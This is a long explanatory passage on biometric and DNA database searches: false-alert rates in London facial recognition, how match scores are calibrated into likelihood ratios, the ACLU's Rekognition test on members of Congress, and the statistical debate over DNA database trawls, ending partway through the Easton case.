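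The per-alert error rate matters more to an officer deciding how to approach someone, and to the person approached. It was long the critics' strongest statistic. The force's deployment records give a rate of 87.5% for 2020, according to South East Londoner, and 0.56% for 2025. After the system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, officers held him for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge.

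The police reply that false alerts are now rare and any resulting stops are brief. Officers arrested none of the ten people in the 2025 report. They did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* adds that trained officers review every alert before acting. Eight of the ten people were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and the force said the sample was too small for the imbalance to be statistically significant.

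The per-alert rate now also favours the police, so part of the dispute has moved to what a correct alert is worth. Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people flagged in the 2025 report were not wanted for arrest. The watchlist also includes people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders. In one case the cameras picked out a man whose court order barred him from private browsing. Officers found that he was using an app that hid his search history, and he went to prison. In the 2026 record, about 1,500 of the 2,880 alerts led to an arrest, and the rest led to another outcome or no action. Nearly all of the alerts count as correct hits in the formula, which depends only on whether the system picked out the right person.

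## What a confidence score means and how it is calibrated

An investigator needs a likelihood ratio to work out the probability that a particular entry is the right one, but a search system supplies only a score. Converting the score into a likelihood ratio requires measurement, because a score has no fixed meaning even when the supplier presents it as a percentage.

### Scores on different scales

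Grother shows the scores that four algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An IDEMIA algorithm from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because with either algorithm fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs. NEC's gave 0.562, a score reached by one in 500 comparisons between different people, and Cogent's gave 2,521, a score reached by nearly half of them.

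Thresholds vary just as widely between suppliers on the same test. In one NIST fingerprint test, algorithms search 1.6 million people using prints of both index fingers. The table gives the threshold T that each algorithm needed to reach each of three false positive identification rates. The figures come from NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card innovatrics+0002* (2025) for the Slovak supplier Innovatrics, *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2026) for NEC, and *FpVTE 2012—Class A* and its NIST successor for two versions from the US company ROC.

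| Algorithm | T at FPIR 1% | T at FPIR 0.5% | T at FPIR 0.1% | True matches missed at FPIR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics 0002 | 326,491 | 614,984 | 2,422,541 | 0.05% |
| NEC 0003 | 627 | 675 | 806 | 0.04% |
| ROC 0002 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 | 0.9938 | 0.11% |
| ROC 0003 | 0.2848 | 0.2918 | 0.3088 | 0.04% |

With ROC's earlier version, raising T from 0.9924 to 0.9938 cuts false alarms tenfold. Rounding 0.9938 to "99%" in a manual would make the stricter threshold lower than the looser one. An operator who installed the next version and left T at 0.9938 would require a score more than three times as high as the new version needs.

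Innovatrics' scale changed even more. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* puts the 0.1% threshold of a later submission at 0.916, down from 2,422,541. NIST completed that test on 3 June 2026 (NIST, *innovatrics+0006*, 2026). The old version missed only 0.05% of true matches, so almost all true matches scored above 2.4 million, although Biometric Update treats the drop as a major gain and says the old threshold admitted only "impractically high similarity scores". The size of a threshold doesn't measure accuracy, and a lower threshold is an improvement only if the miss rate also falls.

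The right threshold can also vary within one version of an algorithm. In NIST's test with a gallery of 3 million people, NEC's algorithm needed a T of 435 for an FPIR of 0.1% when the probe contained all ten fingers, and 747 when it contained only the left hand. An office that set T at 435 and then searched with only left hands would get false alarms in more than 1% of non-mated searches, over ten times its target.

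Some suppliers tie their scale to an error rate. Innovatrics describes the score in one of its software kits as approximately −10 × log₁₀ of the false match rate (FMR), so a score of 60 corresponds to one false match in a million. The company derived its figures from 200,000 pairs of different fingerprints and warns that the relation varies with the scanner, the finger and the quality of the print. That many pairs should produce only two false matches at a score of 50, so the correspondence at 60 is largely extrapolated. The formula also covers only comparisons between different people, while a likelihood ratio depends on how true matches score as well.

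### From scores to likelihood ratios

Geradts (2026) holds in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should be right for the particular case, not only on average. To estimate a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs two sets of scores from the same algorithm version, one from pairs known to share a source and one from pairs known not to. The pairs should resemble the case in cameras, image quality and people.

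The most direct way to calculate a likelihood ratio is to fit one curve to the scores of true matches and another to the scores of different people, then divide the height of the first by the height of the second at the observed score. On the invented scale used earlier for growing galleries, true matches follow a bell curve with a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2, and one comparison in a billion between different people scores 9 or higher. At exactly 9, the curve for true matches has a height of about 0.0088 and the curve for different people about 0.0000000023, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.8 million.

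The likelihood ratio for a score of exactly 9 is much lower than the ratio for a score of 9 or more, because most true matches score far above 9 while most false ones barely reach it. The ratio for 9 or more is (1 − FNIR) ÷ FMR, or about 990 million. Suppose the gallery has 12 million entries and the right person is in it with probability 0.3. About 97% of all hits scoring 9 or more are then correct, but a hit scoring exactly 9 has only a 12% chance of being correct, a difference that is lost if the system reports only "match".

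Fitted curves can be wrong where data are sparse, so many forensic laboratories use logistic regression instead, which assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a straight line in the score:

ln LR = α + β × score

*Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) describes the procedure for comparing writing styles. The analyst picks the α and β that make the known labels most probable, then applies the formula to the case. Changing α shifts the scale, and changing β stretches it. If α is −10 and β is 20, for example, a score of 0.5 has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is neutral, and a score of 0.85 has one of about 1,100.

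Logistic regression produces the probability that a pair matches, which depends on the proportion of matching pairs in the training data. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes converting this probability into odds and then into a likelihood ratio. If the training data give matching and non-matching pairs equal weight, the odds equal the likelihood ratio. With nine non-matching pairs for every matching one, the analyst has to multiply the odds by nine to get the likelihood ratio.

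*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) tested such methods on simulated data, where the true likelihood ratios are known, and judged logistic regression appropriate. However, its straight line continues beyond the last data point and can yield enormous ratios that no one has tested. Geradts therefore adds upper and lower bounds to keep the ratios within a range that the amount of data can support.

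Isotonic regression drops the straight-line assumption and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the pairs by score, labels each 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match, and averages neighbours wherever a value is lower than the one before it. Labels of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method follows the data closely but needs many pairs. It also gives the highest scores a probability of 1, which implies an infinite likelihood ratio from perhaps two examples.

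Neither method can directly measure the one-in-a-billion rates that large galleries require. For those, an analyst can model only the tail, using the highest scores from a great many comparisons between different people. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima, gives a standard form for the scores above a high cut-off u:

share above x = share above u × (1 + ξ(x − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

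The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the formula to the scores above u. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential tail, and a positive ξ means that high scores become rare more slowly than in that case. The fitted formula gives an error rate for each threshold, including thresholds above the highest observed score.

NEC's fingerprint results show how far off such an extrapolation can be. With the right hand alone, halving the FPIR from 1% to 0.5% raised T by 62 points, from 411 to 473. An exponential tail would put the threshold for 0.1% at about 617, but NIST measured 769. Interpolating between NIST's figures gives an FPIR of about 0.2% at 617, twice the target. The measured threshold is also uncertain, because NIST ran about 20,000 non-mated searches. An FPIR of 0.1% corresponds to about 20 of them, so a few people enrolled twice under different names could change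 the threshold.

### Checking the result

Analysts check a calibration on pairs that played no part in fitting it. Geradts split his 4,991 computer-generated people so that nobody appeared in both parts. A common summary measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over matching pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-matching pairs]

A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Confident errors raise the score sharply. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 adds about 0.001 to the sum in the first average if the pair matches, but about 10 to the sum in the second if it doesn't. To separate poor calibration from poor discrimination, the analyst applies isotonic regression to the test results and recomputes Cllr. The drop is the part that better calibration could have removed.

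A commercial system used in forensic practice had a Cllr of 0.127 on Geradts's simulated security camera stills and 0.347 on his simulated video. Such averages can hide large errors. A single calibration for everyone gave likelihood ratios that were off by about a factor of five between the most overstated and most understated ancestry groups. Yet calibrating each group separately did not improve the overall Cllr.

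Calibration is hardest to check at the extremes of the scale, because few test pairs have scores there. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), which compares glass fragments, trained its best model 21 times and plotted the calibration of the worst, median and best runs. Even in the best run, the most extreme likelihood ratios were about ten times too strong. In the median run, a few non-matching pairs with high ratios badly distorted the top of the scale. Searches of large galleries depend on this part of the scale, since only very large ratios can overcome a small prior.

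### When the prior changes

Suppose a supplier calibrates a model perfectly on a test set in which half the pairs match. When the model reports 99%, exactly 99 of every 100 such pairs match. The odds are 99 to 1 and the prior odds in the test set were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 99. A user whose pairs rarely match has to apply that ratio to a different prior. If s is the stated probability, a the share of matching pairs in the calibration data and b the prior in actual use, then Bayes's rule gives

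odds in use = [s ÷ (1 − s)] × [(1 − a) ÷ a] × [b ÷ (1 − b)]

The first factor turns the stated probability into odds, the second removes the old prior, and the third applies the new one. Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds turns them back into a probability. The table shows the results for three stated probabilities from a balanced test set.

| Prior in use | Stated 90% | Stated 99% | Stated 99.9% |
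|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

A search makes this worse by giving many wrong entries a chance to look convincing. Scores with a likelihood ratio of at least 99 are at least 99 times as common among matching pairs as among non-matching pairs, so at most one in 99 non-matching pairs can receive them. That rate is low for a single comparison, but in a gallery of 25,000 it would allow about 250 wrong entries to show "99%" or more, even if the calibration is correct.

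A perfectly calibrated model is not necessarily useful. On the balanced test set, a model that gives every pair a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two pairs apart. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models that grade answers, therefore relies mainly on measures that also penalise uninformative predictions.

The correction formula assumes that only the share of matching pairs has changed, which statisticians call label shift. If the deployment also has worse cameras or different people, the score distributions for true and false matches change, and s ÷ (1 − s) no longer gives the right likelihood ratio. An operator can correct for rarer matches with the formula alone, but needs new labelled pairs to correct for worse cameras.

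### Amazon Rekognition and the members of Congress

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells to the public, on members of the US Congress. The ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for every sitting member, using Amazon's default match settings. The test cost $12.33 and matched 28 members to photographs of other people (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

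Amazon's reply, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) records it, put the number of members at 535 and the default threshold at 80%. The false match rate then depends on what one counts:

- 28 of 535 searches is about 5.2%, or one member in 19.
- 535 searches of 25,000 photographs make about 13.4 million comparisons, and 28 of those is about 2 in a million.

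Both figures are correct, but the first estimates FPIR, assuming none of the members was in the gallery, and the second estimates FMR. An engineer who looks only at the second might well call 80% strict, since many one-to-one systems operate at similar rates. By the binomial formula, though, the same setting would falsely match about 42% of members against a gallery of 250,000 and about 88% against a gallery of a million.

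The test also shows that "80%" cannot be the probability of a match. All 28 hits were wrong, because there were presumably no true matches to find. Raising T could have reduced the number of hits but could not have made any of them correct. For the same reason, the test did not measure how many true matches Rekognition would miss at any setting.

Amazon objected that the default setting suited many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%. The Washington Times (2018) quotes the company calling 80% acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs" and the like. Amazon also said that police almost always use the service to narrow the candidates for human review.

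The objection is partly fair, because a higher threshold does reduce false matches. But the ACLU had used the default settings, and a police force can't work out from a recommended score of 99% how many false matches to expect from its own gallery. Reducing the FPIR to 0.1% with 25,000 photographs would require an FMR of about 4 in 100 million, some 50 times lower than the ACLU's test implies. With a million photographs, the FMR would have to be 40 times lower again. Only measurement can show whether a score of 99% achieves either rate.

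Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches, or about 11, were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. If the errors had been spread evenly, there would have been five or six. According to the ACLU, Representatives Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, who were both falsely matched, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, on the day the results came out to demand a meeting.

The argument about settings resumed in January 2019, when researchers published a critical study of Rekognition. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* called the study misleading and said that judging a system's accuracy requires knowing what it predicts and with what confidence. The same information is needed to judge a system's accuracy at a default threshold of 80%.

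The technology has improved a great deal since then. In 2024, NEC's algorithms kept the FPIR to 0.1% with 12 million mugshots and still found nearly every true match. At that FPIR, 535 non-mated searches would have about a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even though the gallery was 480 times larger than the ACLU's. NIST got the 0.1% rate by choosing T for that algorithm and that gallery.

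### Whether calibration survives new conditions

Most recent work on calibration concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a set of categories. The methods for calibrating them closely resemble those for match scores. For instance, temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one fitted number, which is similar to choosing β in the logistic formula. Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy.

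*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) corrupted test images to increasing degrees. Calibration fitted on clean images helped when the corruption was mild, helped much less as it grew, and could make confidence values worse than no calibration when it was severe. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ran a similar test on models that interpret satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so stated confidence and accuracy were still about 40 percentage points apart. The temperature was fitted only on clear images, so it did not account for clouds.

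Averaging several models helped somewhat in the satellite tests, and a different type of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but no method fully solved the problem. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) held the model fixed and changed only the test conditions. Temperature scaling looked somewhat better on calibration measures, but the evidence did not support a general claim that it is robust. The overall average also hid differences between conditions.

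These studies probably understate the difficulty for large searches. An average gap in confidence mostly reflects ordinary predictions, while a search of a million entries depends on errors that occur once in millions of comparisons.

Geradts's results on faces are more encouraging. He calibrated the commercial system on synthetic security camera stills, then applied that calibration to SCface, a set of real surveillance photographs of 130 people. Before calibration, he rescaled each score using the mean and spread of the same image's scores against 600 synthetic faces. The Cllr was 0.020, compared with 0.018 for a calibration fitted on SCface itself. Without rescaling, it was 0.13, and the likelihood ratios were conservative.

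A variant that rescaled by only the 100 highest scores was unsafe, because it gave 4% to 7% of pairs of different people a likelihood ratio above 1. Geradts chose the successful combination after comparing several, and says it needs confirming on other real footage. Even that combination gave misleading evidence in 0.5% of pairs. In a gallery of 100,000, about 500 wrong entries would get a likelihood ratio supporting a match, most of them probably only weakly.

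Voice recognition researchers have tried adapting the calibration to each comparison. *AMECxSV* (2026) uses information about the recordings to adjust how the system converts scores. It also cites earlier work in which a system selects calibration data to suit each comparison and rejects comparisons where the calibration does not fit. Rejection lowers the error rate among the remaining comparisons but leaves some without an answer.

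## What the DNA database-search debate was about

DNA matching avoids most of the problems with scores, because two complete profiles either match or don't, and laboratories can estimate how rare a profile is. Yet statisticians and lawyers have argued for decades over whether a match is weaker evidence when the police found the suspect by searching a database.

The two sides of the debate disagreed about the strength of the evidence from a match by a factor roughly equal to the size of the database. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) gives the example of a US search of the profiles of about 14 million convicted offenders. If one unrelated person in a billion has the crime scene profile, the match counts as one-in-a-billion evidence on one view and roughly 1-in-70 on the other.

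A laboratory builds a DNA profile by measuring a few places on the genome, called loci, where people vary a lot. The random match probability, p, is the probability that an unrelated person has the same profile. It is calculated by multiplying the frequencies of the measurements at each locus. In the late 1990s, p typically ranged from one in millions to one in many billions (Donnelly and Friedman, 1999, *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*).

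Donnelly, a statistician, and Friedman, a law professor, contrast two situations. In a "confirmation case", other evidence already points to someone, and the police test him and he matches. In a "trawl case", the police have a crime sample but no suspect, and they search a database and find one match. Forensic writers usually use n for the size of the database, which corresponds to N for face galleries.

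### The case for discounting the match

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, appointed two committees that dealt with the question. When the first reported in 1992, laboratories typed only three to five loci, according to the National Academies. The committee gave the example of a profile with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, which has about a 10% chance of turning up by coincidence among 1,000 people. It objected that an investigator who "fishes through the databank" tests many hypotheses instead of one.

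The committee therefore wanted laboratories to treat a database match only as grounds for testing further loci, and to tell the jury only how rare the profile was at those loci. Scientists do the same when they notice a pattern in old data and run a new experiment to test it. In Donnelly and Friedman's example, a search of 100,000 profiles finds a match with a p of 1 in 10 million. The suspect also matches at the further loci, where p is 1 in a million. The probability for all the loci together is 1 in 10 trillion, but under the committee's rule the jury hears only the 1 in a million figure.

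The second committee, in 1996, pointed out that a crime sample may be too small to yield enough further loci. It recommended letting the jury hear about the original match, but with p multiplied by the number of people in the database. Statisticians call this the np rule. With a p of 1 in a million and 100,000 profiles, the expert would report 1 in 10.

The 1996 committee used an analogy with coin tosses. Twenty fair coins, each tossed once, all land heads about one time in a million, so a tester who sees that result has reason to doubt that the coins are fair. But a tester who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually see it with fair coins. The committee treated each profile in the database as another round of tosses. If the person who left the sample is not in the database, the probability of at least one match is about np when that product is small, just as the false positive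 identification rate (FPIR) of a face search is about N × FMR.

The Danish statistician Anders Stockmarr rejected the coin argument but arrived at the same factor in 1999. Storvik and Egeland (2006), in *The DNA database search controversy revisited*, summarise his main objection: the hypothesis that this particular suspect left the sample depends on the data, because nobody would have proposed it before the search picked him out. The hypothesis that the source is somewhere in the database does not have this defect. Stockmarr calculated the likelihood ratio for that hypothesis from two probabilities:

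- If the source is in the database, the source matches for certain and the other n − 1 people all fail to match with probability (1 − p)^(n−1).
- If the source is not in the database, any one of the n people could be the single chance match, which has probability np(1 − p)^(n−1).

The likelihood ratio is 1/(np), where n is the number of people in the database and p is the probability that a random person's profile matches, so Stockmarr concluded that searching a database weakens the evidence. Once the search has produced a single match, "the source is in the database" and "the matching person is the source" are equivalent, because the search has ruled out everyone else in the database.

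### The case for a slightly stronger match

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, ask whether this suspect left the sample, since that is the question before the court. The evidence is that he matches and the other people in the database don't. The probability of his match is the same however the police came to test him. The other people's non-matches add a little to the case against him, because each of them was a possible source until the search excluded them.

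Donnelly and Friedman replace the committee's coins with a piggy bank that holds one biased coin among fair ones. A tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin twenty times. One lands heads every time, and the rest land heads about ten times each. The other coins' ordinary results make the all-heads coin slightly more likely to be the biased one, because they rule out some of the alternatives.

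The size of the effect follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose M people could have left the sample and all are equally likely to have done so. The database holds n of them, and exactly one matches. Each possible source gets a weight, which is the prior probability of 1/M times the probability of the search result if that person is the source:

- The matching person has weight (1/M) × (1 − p)^(n−1), because he matches for certain and the others have to fail to match.
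- The other n − 1 people in the database have weight zero, because the source would have matched.
- Each of the M − n people outside the database has weight (1/M) × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because the suspect would have to match by chance.

The probability for the matching person is his weight divided by the total. The terms 1/M and (1 − p)^(n−1) cancel, which leaves

P(the matching person is the source) = 1 / [1 + (M − n)p]

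The term (M − n)p is the expected number of matches among untested people. Suppose a city has a million possible sources, 100,000 of them in the database, and p is 1 in a million. The expected number of matches among the 900,000 untested people is 0.9, so the probability that the suspect is the source is 1/1.9, or about 53%. If the police had tested only the suspect, the expected number would be almost exactly 1 and the probability about 50%. The search therefore raises the probability by about three percentage points.

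Stockmarr's ratio leads to the same 53% when multiplied by the prior odds for his own hypothesis, that the source is in the database. The ratio 1/(np) is 10 and the prior odds n/(M − n) are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 10 to 9.

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matching person is the source | 1 to 999,999 | about 1.1 million | 10 to 9 |
| Someone in the database is the source | 1 to 9 | 10 | 10 to 9 |

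Combining a ratio from one row with a prior from another gives a badly wrong answer, even though each number is correct in its own row. A juror who applies the ratio of 10 to the one-in-a-million prior for the defendant gets a probability of 1 in 100,000. A juror who applies the ratio of a million to odds of 1 to 9 gets odds of about 111,000 to 1.

### Tests of the np rule

Balding and Donnelly imagine a database that covers everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person is the source, laboratory errors aside. The posterior formula gives the same result, because M − n is zero and the probability is 1. Under the np rule, the match would be worthless because a search of everyone was certain to find one. The 1996 committee accepted that searching the whole population should give a definitive answer, and wrote that the analysis "must take that into account" for large databases.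 Donnelly and Friedman complain that it never explained how.

Stockmarr's approach does somewhat better here. The prior odds, n/(M − n), become infinite when the database covers everyone, so the posterior is right. But in a city of a million people, with p equal to 1 in a million, the expert would report a ratio, 1/(np), of only 1, and a jury would take that as no evidence.

The police might also have a suspect who matches before they search the database as a precaution. If nobody else matches, the np rule seems to make the evidence against him weaker than it was before the search. Balding and Donnelly point out that a "cunning defence lawyer" could demand such a search and then argue that the lack of other matches had helped the client.

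A badly degraded sample gives an even stranger result. Suppose the laboratory can read only a few loci, so p is 1 in 10,000, and a search of the same 100,000 people produces exactly one match. The ratio 1/(np) is then 0.1, which counts against the hypothesis that the source is in the database. On average, about ten people would match by chance, and a source in the database would add another match, so finding only one lowers the probability that the source is there from 10% to 1.1%. But it raises the probability that the matching person is the source from one in a million to the same 1.1%. If an expert presented the ratio of 0.1 as the strength of the evidence against the matching person, that person could claim that the match helped to clear him.

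These cases show that np can't measure the strength of a match against a particular person, but not that a database match makes a strong case. Donnelly and Friedman attribute part of the intuition behind the np rule to trawls often producing suspects against whom there is little other evidence. By their formulas, the overall case in the city example is stronger against a suspect found in the ordinary way than against one found by a trawl if he already seemed more than 1.11 times as likely as the average resident to be the source of the DNA. If an eyewitness had made him 100 times as likely, the same DNA match would give a probability of 99%, compared with 53% after a trawl.

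The other evidence can also point away from the suspect. Donnelly and Friedman cite *Regina v. Adams*, an English rape case in which almost the only evidence against Adams besides the DNA was that he lived and worked in the area. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up. She described a man in his early twenties and thought Adams looked in his forties, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. In the city example, evidence that made a suspect 20 times less likely than the average resident would reduce the 53% to about 5%.

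### What the jury should hear

Donnelly and Friedman recommend that the expert report the same p in both situations. After a trawl, the expert could add that the laboratory compared the sample with a stated number of other profiles and found no match. But jurors may infer from this that the defendant was in the database because of an earlier conviction. Donnelly and Friedman would therefore leave it out unless it adds enough to the evidence, which it does mainly when the database is large compared with the population.

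They also oppose the 1992 committee's rule. Each test uses up part of an irreplaceable crime sample, and reserving good loci for a second test weakens every first search. Reporting only the second result also discards information. If the suspect in the city example matches at further loci, and the p for those loci alone is 1 in a million, the combined p is 1 in a trillion and the probability that he is the source is above 99.9999%. Someone who started from equal priors and knew only the second result would put that probability at 50%.

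Donnelly and Friedman's recommendation has a weakness that the 1996 committee's rule addresses, though clumsily. A juror who hears "one in a million" may think the defendant is almost certainly the source, when without other evidence the probability in this city is 53%. The defence can argue, as Donnelly and Friedman suggest, that several other people in the world may have the same profile. But the jury then depends on a lawyer to tell them the more useful fact that about one untested person in the city would be expected to match. An expert could state that number directly if the court accepted an estimate of how many people could have left the sample.

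### Attempts to reconcile the two sides

Balding (2002) argued in *The DNA database search controversy* that Stockmarr and the 1996 committee were wrong. According to Storvik and Egeland, one of his reasons was that the usual concern behind adjusting for many hypotheses does not apply to a database search, because at most one of the hypotheses "this person is the source" can be true.

Meester and Sjerps (2003), in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*, were more conciliatory. They compared the dispute with a similar two-stain problem, argued that likelihood ratios have fundamental difficulties of their own, and proposed focusing on the posterior odds. In the table above, the two likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 110,000, but the posterior odds agree. Posterior odds are difficult to use in practice because they require a prior, which courts generally regard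 as a matter for the jury rather than the laboratory.

Storvik and Egeland explain the gap using error rates, which suit search systems well. They consider a rule that accuses the matching person whenever exactly one person matches, and ask how often it would accuse the wrong person. With the city's numbers, 1,000 searches for different crimes would turn out roughly as follows.

| Result of the search | Source in the database (100 searches) | Source not in the database (900 searches) |
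|---|---|---|
| No match | 0 | 814 |
| Exactly one match | 90 | 81 |
| Two or more matches | 10 | 4 |

The rule accuses the wrong person in 81 of the 1,000 searches, or about 8%, which is close to the 10% that np gives. But this rate is small because it includes the 829 searches that accuse nobody. Among the 171 searches with exactly one match, the rule is wrong in 81, or 47%, and right in the other 53%, as Bayes's rule predicts. Storvik and Egeland conclude that the conditional rate, which counts only the cases that go to trial, is the relevant one.

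They also notice that the unconditional error rate is always the smaller of the two, the reverse of what the 1996 committee and Stockmarr intended. The committee meant np to be a cautious figure that protects defendants. It is more cautious than p, but a juror who takes the 1 in 10 as the chance that the police have the wrong man will be far too confident in the suspect's guilt.

Later work has mostly moved from the mathematics to the choice of what to report. Meester and Slooten (2019), in *DNA database matches*, regard the posterior odds as settled and find 1/p more natural for some searches and 1/(np) for others. One of their criteria is which ratio is closer to the posterior odds, given the information in the case. In the city trawl, the posterior odds are 1.1, so 1/(np), which is 10, is much closer than 1/p, which is a million. If the police already had a suspect who was as likely as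 not to be the source, the posterior odds would be about a million and 1/p would be the better guide.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, still calls the controversy unresolved and proposes another way to settle it. He argues that Balding's side is right when np is far below 1, as in modern DNA searches with a p of around 1 in a trillion, and that Stockmarr's caution applies when np is far above 1, as in surveillance systems that flag people for many weak coincidences. This contrast is useful in practice, but the reliability of a hit depends on (M − n)p, the expected number of matches among untested people who could have left the sample, rather than on np. Suppose the police search 1,000 profiles with a p of 1 in a million, and a billion people could have left the sample. Then np is only 0.001, but about 1,000 untested people would match, so a hit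 has about a 0.1% chance of being correct.

### How far the assumptions hold

The posterior formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to be the source beforehand, which is rarely true of a police database. Donnelly and Friedman allow for this with a multiplier, m, which is how many times as likely a person in the database is to be the source as a person outside it. The posterior odds are then m ÷ [(M − n)p]. If the city's database holds people with relevant convictions and m is 10, the probability rises from 53% to 92%. If most of the people in it have moved away and m is 0.1, the probability falls to 10%.

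m can change as the database grows. In *Forensic identification*, Slooten and Meester (2012) give an example where p is 1 in 10 million. A database of 100,000 people has a 20% chance of containing the offender, and 25 out of 26 single matches are correct. Enlarging it to 2 million people raises that chance to 50%. Searches then produce a single match about half the time instead of a fifth, but one in six of those matches is with an innocent person. Searching the larger database solves about twice as many cases and wrongly points to about ten times as many people.

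Relatives break the assumption that everyone has the same probability p of matching. Slooten and Meester consider a suspect with three brothers, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing his profile, compared with 1 in 10 million for a stranger. They give the suspect a prior probability of 40% and each brother 10%. Allowing for the brothers reduces the likelihood ratio from 10 million to about 2,000, although the probability that the suspect is the source stays above 99.9% because his prior was high. In the city example, a brother would hardly matter because he would have the same one-in-a-million prior as everyone else. Relatives therefore matter when there is some reason to suspect them in particular.

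The estimate of p is also uncertain, which favours the suspect. Slooten and Meester show that the formula should use p + σ²/p instead of p, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate. For a population of 10 million and a p of 1 in 100 million, a standard deviation equal to p reduces the probability from 91% to 83%.

Laboratory error can matter more than any of this, because mistakes may be far more common than chance matches. Donnelly and Friedman stress that the relevant probability is the chance of an error that would produce this particular match. A lottery announcer may misread the winning number, for example, but is very unlikely to read out any given wrong one. Suppose an error in one search in 1,000 makes the crime sample match a random member of the 100,000. The chance that a search produces such an error and that it matches this suspect is only 1 in 100 million, which adds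 1% to a p of 1 in a million.

If contamination between the suspect's sample and the crime sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a false match, the likelihood ratio can't exceed about 10,000, no matter how many loci the laboratory types. Donnelly and Friedman expect such errors to be rarer after a database search, because laboratories profile the two samples at different times and often in different places. In an ordinary case, one laboratory may handle both within days.

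The formula also applies only when there is exactly one match. If two people in the city's database match, each has a 34% probability of being the source, and there is a 31% probability that the source is someone else. The calculation is the same as for a face search in which two entries score highly, except that each matching DNA profile has the same likelihood ratio, 1/p.

### Two numbers for one threshold

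For a search system with a threshold, np is approximately the FPIR, and the posterior is the share of single hits that are correct. An operator can calculate np before running searches, but calculating the posterior also requires an estimate of M, which the matching software can't supply.

Searches with the same np can have very different posteriors. Suppose two police forces each search 100,000 profiles at a p of 1 in a million, so both have an np of 0.1. One polices an island where 200,000 people could have left the sample, and a single match there has a 91% probability of being correct. The other investigates a crime that any of 60 million people could have committed, and a single match has a 1.6% probability of being correct. If both forces quote "1 in 10" as the reliability of their searches, they describe a strong lead and a nearly worthless one in the same way.

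A change to a system can also make one of the two numbers worse and the other better. If the city enlarges its database from 100,000 to 500,000 of its million residents, with every resident still equally likely to be the source, np rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Searches for people outside the database then return a false match about four times as often, but the probability that a single match is correct rises from 53% to 67%. A deployer who tracks only np would think the system had got worse, while one who tracks only the posterior would miss the increase in innocent people matched when the source isn't enrolled.

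## Chance matches in real DNA databases and cut-offs tied to database size

Chance matches were rare while DNA databases were small. As police forces added hundreds of thousands of people and began searching with old or damaged samples, the expected number of chance matches, np, grew large enough to affect real cases.

### Easton and Puckett

In 1999, English police searched the national database with a DNA profile from a burglary in Bolton and matched a man from Swindon. The Justice Gap names him as Raymond Easton, a 49-year-old with Parkinson's disease who lived 175 miles from the burglary. The profile covered six loci, and the laboratory reported its frequency as 1 in 37 million (Thompson 2012, *Forensic DNA Evidence*). Easton had an alibi, and the police asked for a retest at ten loci (Scoop's *UK DNA Mismatch*), which excluded him.

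The database held about 666,000 people, so np was about 0.018. If the burglar wasn't enrolled, only one such search in 56 would return a chance match. But the police ran a great many searches. Donnelly and Friedman note that the database had matched 28,000 people to crime scenes by October 1998. A thousand searches like the Bolton one for people who weren't enrolled would produce about 18 chance matches. If all 60 million people in the country were equally likely to be the burglar, the match had a 38% probability of being correct, before anyone considered Easton's health or the distance.

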